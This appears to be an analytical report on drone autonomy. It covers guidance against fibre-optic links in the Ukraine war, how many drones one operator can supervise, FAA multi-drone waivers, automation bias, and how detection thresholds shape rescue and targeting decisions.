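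RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) reports that analysts identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by medium-range drones, which fly 30 to 200 kilometres. Strikes had been rising since January. The report doesn't give the number of launches, so we can't tell from the count how well the guidance works. If 76% of the drones succeeded, 130 strikes would take about 170 launches, and if 10% did, they would take 1,300. The campaign may matter a great deal to the war in either case, especially if the drones are cheap.

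Guidance should still help these aircraft more than it helps quadcopters, because these aircraft tend to lose their video late, near the ground, when the pilot may already have marked a target, as in the bottom row of the table.

The evidence for FPV drones is less encouraging. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (May 2026) gives a typical effectiveness of 20–50%, based on Ukrainian sources and "fragmentary data". That is no better than the 30–50% that Makarchuk gave for most units in 2024. If most FPV drones now had guidance that raised their effectiveness to 70–80%, the typical figure should be much higher.

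Several things could have kept it down. Defences have improved, and "effectiveness" may mean disabling the target, which is harder than hitting it. The same article cites data from Ukrainian special operators showing that stopping a heavily protected armoured vehicle takes an average of 10 to 15 FPV quadcopters. Guidance gets a drone to the vehicle but doesn't make its explosive charge stronger. To separate these causes, a brigade would have to give the same crews guided and unguided drones on alternate missions and record when each link failed. The 20 flights that UAS Vision reports did not include such a comparison.

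### A cable instead

Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after the link fails, while a fibre-optic cable makes the link less likely to fail. In the model, a drone whose cable survives 90% of flights succeeds 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), compared with 52% for a radio drone with terminal guidance in the mixed case. The cable drone has the higher success rate as long as its cable survives at least three flights in four.

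It is uncertain whether cables last that well. In *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), a drone commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade with the call sign Yas said that a fully working fibre-optic drone had roughly a 50% chance of striking its target, and that a radio drone's chance of reaching its target could fall to 30%. If his pilots hit 70% of the time over a working link, a 50% strike rate implies that the cable lasted on about 71% of flights. Army Technology cites a much worse figure, a miss rate of up to 80% for fibre-optic drones. Yas said that careless handling could tear the fibre and that unskilled pilots lost many drones.

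DroneXL (2026) reports that long flights regularly snap the fibre-optic cable, and describes a drone that an engineer in one Ukrainian platoon built with a radio as well, so the pilot has a backup if the cable breaks. The drone costs about $60 more than an ordinary fibre-optic one, which seems a small price for a backup, though the radio is as easy to jam as any other.

Jajcay put the materials for a radio FPV sortie at about $500 and said that 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone. The head of The Fourth Law, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* that his system makes strikes two to four times as effective while adding about 10% to costs. He sells the system, but the model gives a similar gain when many failures come late or the pilot is a novice. Combining these prices with the model's success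 rates gives a rough cost per hit:

| Drone | Cost per flight | Success rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, no guidance | $500 | 28% | about $1,790 |
| Radio with guidance, mixed failures | $550 | 52% | about $1,060 |
| Radio with guidance, all failures early | $550 | 28% | about $1,960 |
| Fibre-optic, cable survives 90% | $1,000 | 63% | about $1,590 |

Guidance costs less than cable where many links fail late in the flight, but more where they fail early. Where some fail early and others late, a crew that can launch only a few drones a day might still choose cable, because it gets more hits from the same number of flights.

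Fibre prices have since risen, and 404 Media reports that fibre-optic drones are much less cost-effective in 2026 than they were three years earlier. In EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, Azhnyuk said that a fibre supply crisis was pushing manufacturers and units towards guidance. Yet by April the army had received nearly as many fibre-optic drones in under four months as in the whole of 2025, despite sharp swings in component prices, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

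Supply and quality have limited the use of fibre-optic cable. When Altman interviewed Yas in May 2025, fewer than 5% of his unit's drones used it, because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months. In January 2026, Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of drones along the whole front. One crew had driven three or four times under fire to deliver a batch that turned out to be defective. The 70% that Vivdych reports for September doesn't contradict the January figure, because it covers only the National Guard and comes eight months later. It shows that a force with enough cable will use a great deal of it, even when guidance is widely available.

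Fibre-optic cable has advantages that a hit rate doesn't measure. Braszko points out that fibre-optic drones don't interfere with each other's signals, so more of them can fly in the same area. Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency. A fibre-optic drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours, because it has no radio transmitter to drain its battery. But most Ukrainian units fly these drones only 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda. The spool can also weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for anything else.

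Guidance and cable can save only the flights that would fail because of the link, which for Jajcay's team were a little over a third of those launched. They don't help a drone that can't take off. About a quarter of the drones the team received had a fault that kept them on the ground, and wind, rain, snow or fog could stop the rest. Few had night vision, in a country where winter nights last 14 hours.

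### When a civil drone loses its link

When the link fails, a civil drone needs to end the flight without hurting anyone. It rarely needs to finish its job, because its owner can usually send it up again later. The software for this can be much simpler than terminal guidance, because it doesn't have to recognise anything.

The operator typically chooses the drone's response to a lost link in its settings before take-off. The drone can hover and wait for contact, land where it is, or climb to a set height and fly back to where it started. A mapping drone on a preset route may carry on, since the pilot wasn't steering it.

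Each response fails in some situations. Landing on the spot is sensible over a field but dangerous over a motorway. Hovering uses up the battery. Flying home works only if the drone knows where it is and the set height clears everything on the way back, including new obstacles such as a recently erected crane. A drone that took off from a moving boat may return to the launch point after the boat has left it.

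Even so, an automatic return home can prevent crashes. Suppose a roofing firm makes 500 flights a year and loses the link on one in 50. Without any automatic response, it could have up to ten crashes a year. If the drone gets home safely in 95% of those cases, the firm would expect one crash every two years and would have to photograph a few roofs again.

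## How many drones one person can run

A drone that can fly itself home after losing its link is also easier to supervise while the link works, because its pilot can safely look away for a while. If that time is long enough, the pilot can run two drones, or perhaps ten. How much labour this saves depends on how often each drone still needs a person, and for how long.

### Neglect time and interaction time

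Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can run effectively, which they called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back up. Olsen and Goodrich wrote of "interaction effort", because much of the work is thinking and is hard to time, but later versions of the formula use time. For drones, it becomes

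drones per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone needs 20 seconds of attention after every 180 seconds alone. During those 180 seconds the pilot can help nine other drones for 20 seconds each, then return to the first. The formula gives 180/20 + 1, or ten drones.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take long enough to cancel out the benefit. Trust matters too, since a person who doubts the software will step in sooner than necessary.

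Ten drones would also keep the pilot busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying at or below 70% would limit the pilot in this example to seven drones.

### Waiting for help

Drones don't take turns needing help. When two need it together, one has to wait, so Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

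drones per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request spends 20 seconds in a queue, the result is 180/40 + 1 = 5.5, or five whole drones. The pilot spends those 20 seconds helping another drone, but the formula counts the wait because the waiting drone is performing below the acceptable level. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

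The wait itself depends on how many drones the pilot has. A standard queueing calculation shows how fast it grows if drones need help at random moments, independently of each other, with the same averages of 180 and 20 seconds:

| Drones | Share of the pilot's time spent helping | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 10 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 19 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 40 seconds |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 200 seconds |

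Whether ten drones are too many for one person depends on what each drone does while it waits for the operator. A mapping quadcopter can hover over a field for 40 seconds with little harm, but a drone drifting towards a power line can't wait that long.

Cummings and Mitchell also measured waiting in an experiment in which twelve people each supervised four simulated armed drones that flew themselves. The operators changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, ordered them to arm and fire. Waiting averaged 35 seconds when drones were in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help.

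Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software's design. The reduction was 36% for the most automated version, which armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods, and its users focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that a good alarm could sometimes increase the number of drones per person more than a better autopilot would.

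### The decisions that remain

Automating the flying removes only part of the operator's work. Suppose a drone spends ten minutes on each roof, and its operator spends one of those minutes correcting its path and another deciding which photographs it should retake. The operator can run five drones at once. If software takes over all the steering, the operator can run ten. Better flying software can't raise that number, because the operator still spends a minute per roof deciding about photographs. To run more drones, the operator would have to make those decisions faster, make fewer of them, or have software make them.

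*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered its robots in an underground exploration contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team could have one human supervisor, and this team had designed its robots to need very little human help. At the team's first field event, the robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location, so the supervisor had to check their reports. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until a better display reduced it.

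An operator's effort rises in proportion to the number of robots when each works alone, but it can rise faster when they need careful coordination, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, two vehicles push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. A person who can supervise ten drones over ten separate roofs may therefore manage far fewer if the drones have to carry one beam together.

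For reasons like these, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues consider it impractical to name one manageable number of drones for all tasks (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026). They expect software to do most of the monitoring, while people assign tasks and deal with new problems.

A delivery company can still use the formula to work out how much of a pilot's time each trip can take. If one pilot supervises 20 drones on 15-minute trips and is busy less than 70% of the time, the limit is about half a minute per trip. That is enough time to approve an alternative landing spot, but not to land the drone by hand.

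### One commander and a hundred machines

The best-known evidence for much higher numbers comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on US Army bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

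The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. They picked a tactic, such as surveying a building, from a menu rather than steering the machines. Software chose suitable machines nearby, which planned their own routes. The team wrote much of the mission in advance, so the commander could launch dozens of machines at the start of a shift with a prepared plan. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander's job to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments.

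Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were above the overload threshold. Some periods were harder. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team wanted as many machines moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Drones were blocking each other above the launch area, and the commander was issuing new orders to free them.

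The true figure could be higher or lower than 3.1%. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using averages from a model of someone supervising a single drone. Watching a swarm is probably harder, which would make the true figure higher. But stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the algorithm apparently counted some of this increase as physical work, which would make the true figure lower.

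The "100" includes simulated machines and counts every machine that took part, rather than the number moving at once. On 16 November the team set out 91 real machines, and the commander used 74 of them while the visitors watched. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different machines, real and simulated. In the same exercise, according to Taranta and colleagues, one user on a rival team led by Northrop Grumman controlled 174 machines, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

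Both of Adams's commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a newly trained operator might do worse. Perception was also easier than in real life because printed markers stood in for people, bombs and clues. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software prone to false identifications could add to the commander's work.

Even these experts struggled when they had to choose individual machines. One said he felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose for him, such as when he had to launch only simulated drones because a real one might have hurt people nearby. OFFSET is strong evidence that one expert can direct a large group through prepared tactics, but much weaker evidence that one person can make a hundred separate decisions well.

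### What regulators have approved

In the United States, a company generally needs the FAA's permission before one pilot can run several small drones at once. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the delivery company Wing allowed one pilot to run up to 50. The waiver was valid from May to August 2025 and applied only in areas closed to anyone not taking part. The drones had to stop at set points on their routes until someone confirmed by eye that they were in position. Those conditions ruled out ordinary deliveries to people's homes.

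The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for another delivery company, Manna, covers operations closer to daily service. From August 2026, it allows one pilot to run up to ten drones out of sight, with flights over people under certain conditions. But the pilot must be inside the operating area, so one office couldn't run drones in several cities. The waiver also forbids carrying other people's property for payment, so Manna can't use it to charge for delivering a restaurant's meals.

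Drones that land and recharge in docks between flights have lower limits. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the FAA had allowed one pilot to operate four docked drones made by the American company Skydio. Earlier permissions for flights beyond the pilot's sight had generally required one pilot per drone. Sunflower Labs, which makes docked security drones, has permission for one pilot to fly up to six at once, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six Drones at Once*.

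| Company | Most drones per pilot | Main restriction or use |
|---|---|---|
| Wing (2025) | 50 | Closed areas only |
| Manna (2026) | 10 | Pilot on site, no paid carriage of others' goods |
| Sunflower Labs | 6 | Docked security drones |
| Skydio (2026) | 4 | Docked drones, waiver conditions not published with the announcement |

Each of the four numbers is a maximum that the FAA set for a particular company and system after accepting a safety case for it. (A proposed US rule, Part 108, would replace much of this case-by-case approval.) A pilot with permission for ten drones may usually run three, because orders are few or because the drones need more help than planned. To show how many drones a pilot can run on a sustained basis, a company would have to publish the average number in the air per pilot on duty over several months, including days with bad weather, along with how often drones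 needed help and how long they waited for it.

### When several drones need help together

The queueing table assumed that drones run into trouble independently. The dangerous cases are events that affect all of them at once, such as a gust front, a network failure or a helicopter crossing the delivery area. If 20 drones each need 20 seconds of one person's help at the same moment, the last one waits more than six minutes. Avoiding the helicopter can be the supervisor's job. According to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*, one of 95 conditions on an earlier FAA approval required Zipline's pilots to steer their drones well clear of crewed aircraft and other drones.

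On 17 November, during OFFSET, winds gusted to 28 miles an hour and the mobile network linking the machines kept failing. When the team finally launched a large group, the commander's display received no position data for about five minutes. Almost at once, quadcopters of an older model began to fall, probably because of the wind. Colleagues urged the commander to recall the rest of that model, but the commander couldn't send the order until the data returned.

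The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, also came that day. The commander was responsible for only 30 simulated machines, but the system was rejecting orders. A working swarm of 90 was easier to handle, so the number of drones a person can run when the system works is a poor guide to how many they can run when it fails.

Adding a second person helps less than one might expect. On 18 November, both commanders shared a swarm of 140 real machines and divided the town between them. One felt that this reduced his workload, but the other felt that it added work because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing near the boundary.

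Taking over a colleague's drones could also lead to mistakes. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, during which one drone vanished, and asked which colour it had been. People made more mistakes when the number of drones jumped by eight or more from one clip to the next than when it stayed the same. Spotting a missing dot is far simpler than supervising aircraft, but a supervisor who suddenly takes on eight more drones may well need time to adjust.

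The FAA requires drones that can stay safe while they wait for the pilot's attention. Manna's and Wing's waivers both require each drone to have an independent system that can bring it down safely if the main control system fails, and they require that one drone's failure not endanger the others. The pilot's console must sound or show an alarm when a drone loses its link or leaves its permitted area, which addresses the problems that went unnoticed in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. A company that wants a higher ratio therefore has to show what each drone will do during the minutes when nobody can attend to it.

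### Counting everyone's work

Drones usually need other people besides a pilot. A claim that one person ran a hundred drones counts only the person who gave the orders. During OFFSET shifts, other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. Batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Keeping 81 drones flying on 15-minute batteries would take more than five battery changes a minute, so if each change took a minute, five or six people would do nothing else.

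Manna's waiver also requires work that doesn't shrink when one pilot takes on more drones. Somebody has to survey each site, keep bystanders out of the launch area, check the parachutes' safety record every week, and make a test flight after maintenance.

The earlier delivery example, with 15-minute trips and pilots at $30 an hour, left these people out. Suppose each delivery also takes 4.5 minutes of other people's time for loading, battery changes, maintenance and customer support, at the same wage:

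| Drones per pilot | Pilot's time per delivery | Other staff's time | Labour cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 4.5 minutes | $9.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 minutes | 4.5 minutes | $4.13 |
| 10 | 1.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | $3.00 |
| 20 | 0.75 minutes | 4.5 minutes | $2.63 |
| 50 | 0.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | $2.40 |

Giving each pilot 20 drones cuts the cost of piloting by 95%, but total labour cost by 73%. Most of the saving comes from the first few drones. Going from one drone per pilot to ten saves $6.75 per delivery, while going from ten to 50 saves only 60 cents and makes five times as many drones depend on one person in a storm. A company already running ten drones per pilot would do better to spend its money on faster loading.

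Companies can also save labour without giving each pilot more drones. Daleo reported in the aviation magazine *FLYING* that the FAA had allowed Zipline to stop using visual observers, who watch the sky for other aircraft from the ground. If a flight had needed one pilot and one observer, removing the observer would halve its crew.

Docks remove much of the work of launching and charging drones, so piloting makes up more of the remaining labour, and giving each pilot more drones saves a larger share of it. But a pilot has to be on duty whenever the drones fly. Sunflower Labs says that one pilot with six drones in the air at once can support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone can fly up to eight hours a day. That works only if the flights are spread evenly around the clock, which takes 168 hours of piloting a week, or just over four full-time pilots. The company would then need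 one pilot for about every four systems, plus repair staff.

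## Why automating perception differs from automating decisions

A pilot with six security drones in the air can't watch six video feeds closely, so software has to do some of the watching. If somebody climbs a fence, the software could draw a box round the climber on the pilot's screen. It could also recommend sending a drone for a closer look, or send one itself. Drawing the box automates perception, whereas recommending or starting the flight automates some or all of the decision, which is a later stage in the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

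Many designers think this boundary matters for safety. If software only labels what is in the picture, a person still has to decide what to do and may notice in the process that a label is wrong. The person has less reason to look at the picture when software recommends or chooses the action. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) therefore advises designers to automate information functions heavily, but decisions only moderately unless the software is fully reliable.

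### Labels and recommendations

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared two kinds of help in an aircraft identification task, using an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw information about an aircraft's status and had to decide for themselves what to do, while others saw a recommendation. Both kinds of help worked well when the aid was right. When it was wrong, participants given a recommendation did worse than those given only status information.

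In a more detailed test in 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman asked 18 people to match friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated command task. An information aid listed the possible pairings with their details. Three decision aids gave advice, ranging from a ranked list of pairings to only the best one. The aids were right 80% of the time in some sessions and 60% in others. At 80%, wrong answers reduced people's accuracy more when they came from a decision aid than from the information aid. At 60%, wrong answers from both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. Giving people information instead of advice therefore reduced the harm from wrong answers only when the information was fairly reliable.

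Leaving the last step to a person may also keep them more alert. In the flight task in *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task this way than under full automation, but that doesn't prove they would have noticed a misidentified target.

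### When the software breaks down

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted software as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage of a task or took over a later stage. While the software worked, more automation went with better performance, with an average rank correlation across experiments of +0.51 on a scale from −1 to +1. When the software failed and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

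The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software for selecting actions, with correlations of +0.68 while the software worked and −0.90 after it failed. The 2014 analysis suggests that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better, so they can take over more easily.

The −0.90 correlation rests on very little evidence. Only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both. A rank correlation also shows which condition did worse, but not by how much. Breakdowns are also easier to notice than mistakes. An operator knows at once when detection software crashes, but a box drawn round a rock looks much like a box drawn round a person. The two aircraft and command experiments bear more directly on whether people catch errors, because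 their aids kept working and gave wrong answers.

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments, and professionals might do better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. Crews were more aware of the situation when they had more automation, the opposite of the predicted effect, and the expected drop in performance during failures did not appear. In a reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, which would make results from simple tasks a poor guide to complex work.

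Some other studies in realistic settings have also found benefits from automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that performance in a complex control environment varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions.

Wickens and three colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the software that guided crews through their procedures kept working. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for real work.

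The objection about the valve is good. The equivalent on a drone would be a motor failing while the warning software still works, and more software could easily help with that. So we can learn little from the nuclear experiment about what happens when a drone's software labels a tractor as a tank. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that experiments on students doing simple tasks may exaggerate how badly a trained crew would cope.

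### Automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. This can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, for example by sending rescuers to a rock that the software has labelled as a person. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by flying past somebody who needed rescuing.

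Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* that errors of commission were not rare even when software only labelled objects and left people free to judge. Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched video from a simulated drone and decided whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker around the object turned red if the software classed it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the software was imperfect and that the final judgement was theirs, but they had only 2.5 seconds to respond.

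In low light, participants were right on about 84% of all trials. When the marker was the wrong colour, their accuracy fell to 43.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A majority vote in simulated teams of eight did no better on these trials, with 42.6% accuracy. Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but everyone in these teams had seen the same wrong colour.

Brain recordings suggested that even the people who followed a wrong marker had registered the difference between targets and other objects. If so, they saw the object correctly, but the marker changed what they did about it.

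A red marker was only a label, but the participants' whole task was to say whether something was a target, so once they accepted the label they had nothing left to decide. A label leaves room for judgement only if the decision also depends on something else. When roof inspection software labels a dark patch as damp, the owner still has to consider the age of the roof, last night's rain and the price of a repair, and any of these may prompt a second look at the photograph. An operator with orders to attack any enemy tank has little left to decide after accepting the label "enemy tank".

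The wording of a label may matter too. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared two software agents, one that gave its opinion of what a target should be labelled and one that reported a target it had already marked. Participants distrusted the first agent more. The study suggests that people may wonder about the reasons for an opinion but accept a finished mark at face value.

Training can probably reduce errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the advice against a picture guide.

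When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8.3% of the time and the public about 18.2%, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the source had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). This information made little difference to the public. The experiment can't show whether the cadets learned this caution at West Point or arrived with it.

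Both groups resisted wrong advice far better than the people watching drone video did. They had more time and had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Software that labels live video rarely lets an operator judge first.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts anyone who kept their original answer as rejecting the advice. Judging by the number of trials, that appears to include people who had agreed with the advice from the start.

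The wider research also suggests that experience reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks suited to their work. Where experts did show bias in their real tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Several of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the software carefully.

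Experts may also have seen the software fail. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that trees can confuse AI targeting and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so his operators have to double-check its target locks. Better software could weaken that habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that sees a false vehicle only once a year may have stopped checking by the time it appears.

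People can also be more careful about some mistakes than others. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats and then received random feedback from a robot, which reduced their accuracy by about 20%. But they were less willing to change an identification from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally. This is mildly reassuring about mistaken attacks on civilians, though participants knew that nobody would die in the simulation.

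### The people nobody sees

These experiments mostly concern wrong answers that appear on a screen. An operator can compare a wrong box with the picture inside it. When the software misses a person, it draws no box, so the operator has nothing to check.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested how well person detectors for aerial search and rescue work in poor conditions. They trained three kinds of detector on clear daylight images and tested them on similar images with simulated smoke, rain, floodwater and darkness. On one of the two image sets, the detectors missed at most 11% of the people they had found in clear conditions when rain was simulated. They missed all of those people when the light was reduced to less than a twentieth, roughly a dim dusk. On 300 real night-time drone images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people.

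An operator who had seen the software work well in rain would have no warning that it had stopped working at dusk. A frame with no detections looks the same whether the valley is empty or the software has missed people there. The operator might then rule out the valley and send the drone elsewhere. That decision isn't automated, but the lack of detections would largely determine it.

The result applies to ordinary cameras, and search teams can use thermal cameras at night, but it is still a serious problem for the argument that automating perception leaves people able to catch errors. People may catch false alarms if they look carefully. To catch misses, they have to search the pictures the software left unmarked, which is the work it was supposed to save them.

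### Decisions inside a recognition system

A detector can only sort objects into the categories its developers gave it. If those categories are "person" and "vehicle", it will label both an ambulance and a rocket launcher as vehicles. An operator looking at the picture may tell them apart, but a program that counts vehicles for a commander cannot. Adding an ambulance category would be a change to the recognition software, but it could affect which objects people attack.

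People choose the training pictures too. The search-and-rescue detectors learned from daylight scenes, which in effect limited them to finding people in daylight. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added moderately darkened pictures to the training. The detectors then found some people in the darkest simulated images, but the improvement didn't carry over to real night photographs.

Someone also has to set the alarm threshold. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and the threshold determines how high the score must be before the operator gets an alert. The simulated search system in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) has two thresholds, which the operator sets for each area or leaves at their defaults. If the score passes the upper threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If it passes only the lower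 one, the drone scans the area further and sends an alert that expires after a time. If the score still doesn't reach the upper threshold, the drone dismisses the object and moves on.

Barr and colleagues require a person to confirm every suspected find, because detectors in earlier tests mistook tree limbs and rocks for people. But if the operator is too busy to look at an alert, the drone can dismiss a possible survivor without human review. Two thresholds determine how often this happens, even though an engineer would consider them part of the perception system.

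### Ten people among a thousand objects

Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 objects after a flood, and 10 of them are people. The software flags 95% of the people and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. On average, it produces

right flags = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

wrong flags = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

If detection software flags 95% of people and 5% of other objects, a search that covers 10 people and 990 other objects will produce about 59 flags, of which only 16% are right. Most are wrong because there are 99 other objects for every person, so even a small share of those objects outnumbers the people. If half the 1,000 objects were people, the same software would produce 475 right flags and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. A test with many people in the pictures can therefore make flags look far more trustworthy than they will be in a search.

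Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong flags but misses more people. Suppose that with a higher threshold, the software flags 80% of the people and 1% of everything else:

| Threshold | People flagged | People missed | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Higher | 8 | 2 | 9.9 | 45% |

Engineers often choose a threshold by its F1 score, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did before their tests. F1 is twice the number of right flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the wrong flags and the misses. The higher threshold scores 0.57 and the lower one 0.28, so an engineer using F1 would choose the higher one. But F1 gives a missed person and a wrong flag equal weight, while a rescue team would gladly look at 40 more pictures of logs to avoid leaving one or two people behind. Better recognition alone can't settle how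 many wrong flags are worth accepting to avoid a miss.

Now suppose the objects are vehicles, the 10 sought ones are enemy rocket launchers, and approving a flag means attacking. The software uses the lower threshold and sends its 59 flags to an operator, who approves every real launcher that it flags:

| How the operator treats wrong flags | Wrong objects attacked | Share of attacks that are right |
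|---|---|---|
| Approves all of them | 49.5 | 16% |
| Approves half | 24.8 | 28% |
| Approves one in ten | 5 | 66% |

An operator in the first row presses a button before every attack, so a person is formally in the loop, but the same 59 objects would be attacked without the button. Whoever set the threshold, together with the software that applied it, determined the targets. The operator influences that choice only by rejecting flagged objects for reasons other than the software's score, such as a red cross on a roof.

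Participants in the low-light drone experiment answered incorrectly on more than half the trials with a wrong label, so an operator who behaved like them would produce results close to the second row or worse. Even an operator as resistant as the cadets, who followed about 8% of wrong advice, would approve about four wrong attacks. These rates come from different tasks and can't predict real strikes, but they suggest how much depends on the operator's checking.

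Choosing from a list has a similar weakness. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises a drone while software rapidly lists possible targets. If the software wrongly lists a civilian aircraft, the pilot may overlook the mistake in the rush. The pilot chooses among the targets, but the software determines which objects count as targets.

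Frequent wrong flags can also make people too quick to dismiss flags. A rescuer who has looked at dozens of logs may start rejecting flags after a glance. If they reject one real person in five, they miss about two people in addition to those the software missed, which would cancel out the benefit of the lower threshold. The best threshold therefore depends on how much checking the operator can keep up, as well as on how much harm each mistake does.

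### Decisions people rarely dispute

Obstacle avoidance includes a decision. When a branch appears ahead, the software has to choose between going left, going right, climbing and stopping. If it chooses a path 20 times a second, it makes 18,000 choices in a 15-minute flight. Nobody wants to approve each one, and a person who tried would usually be too late.

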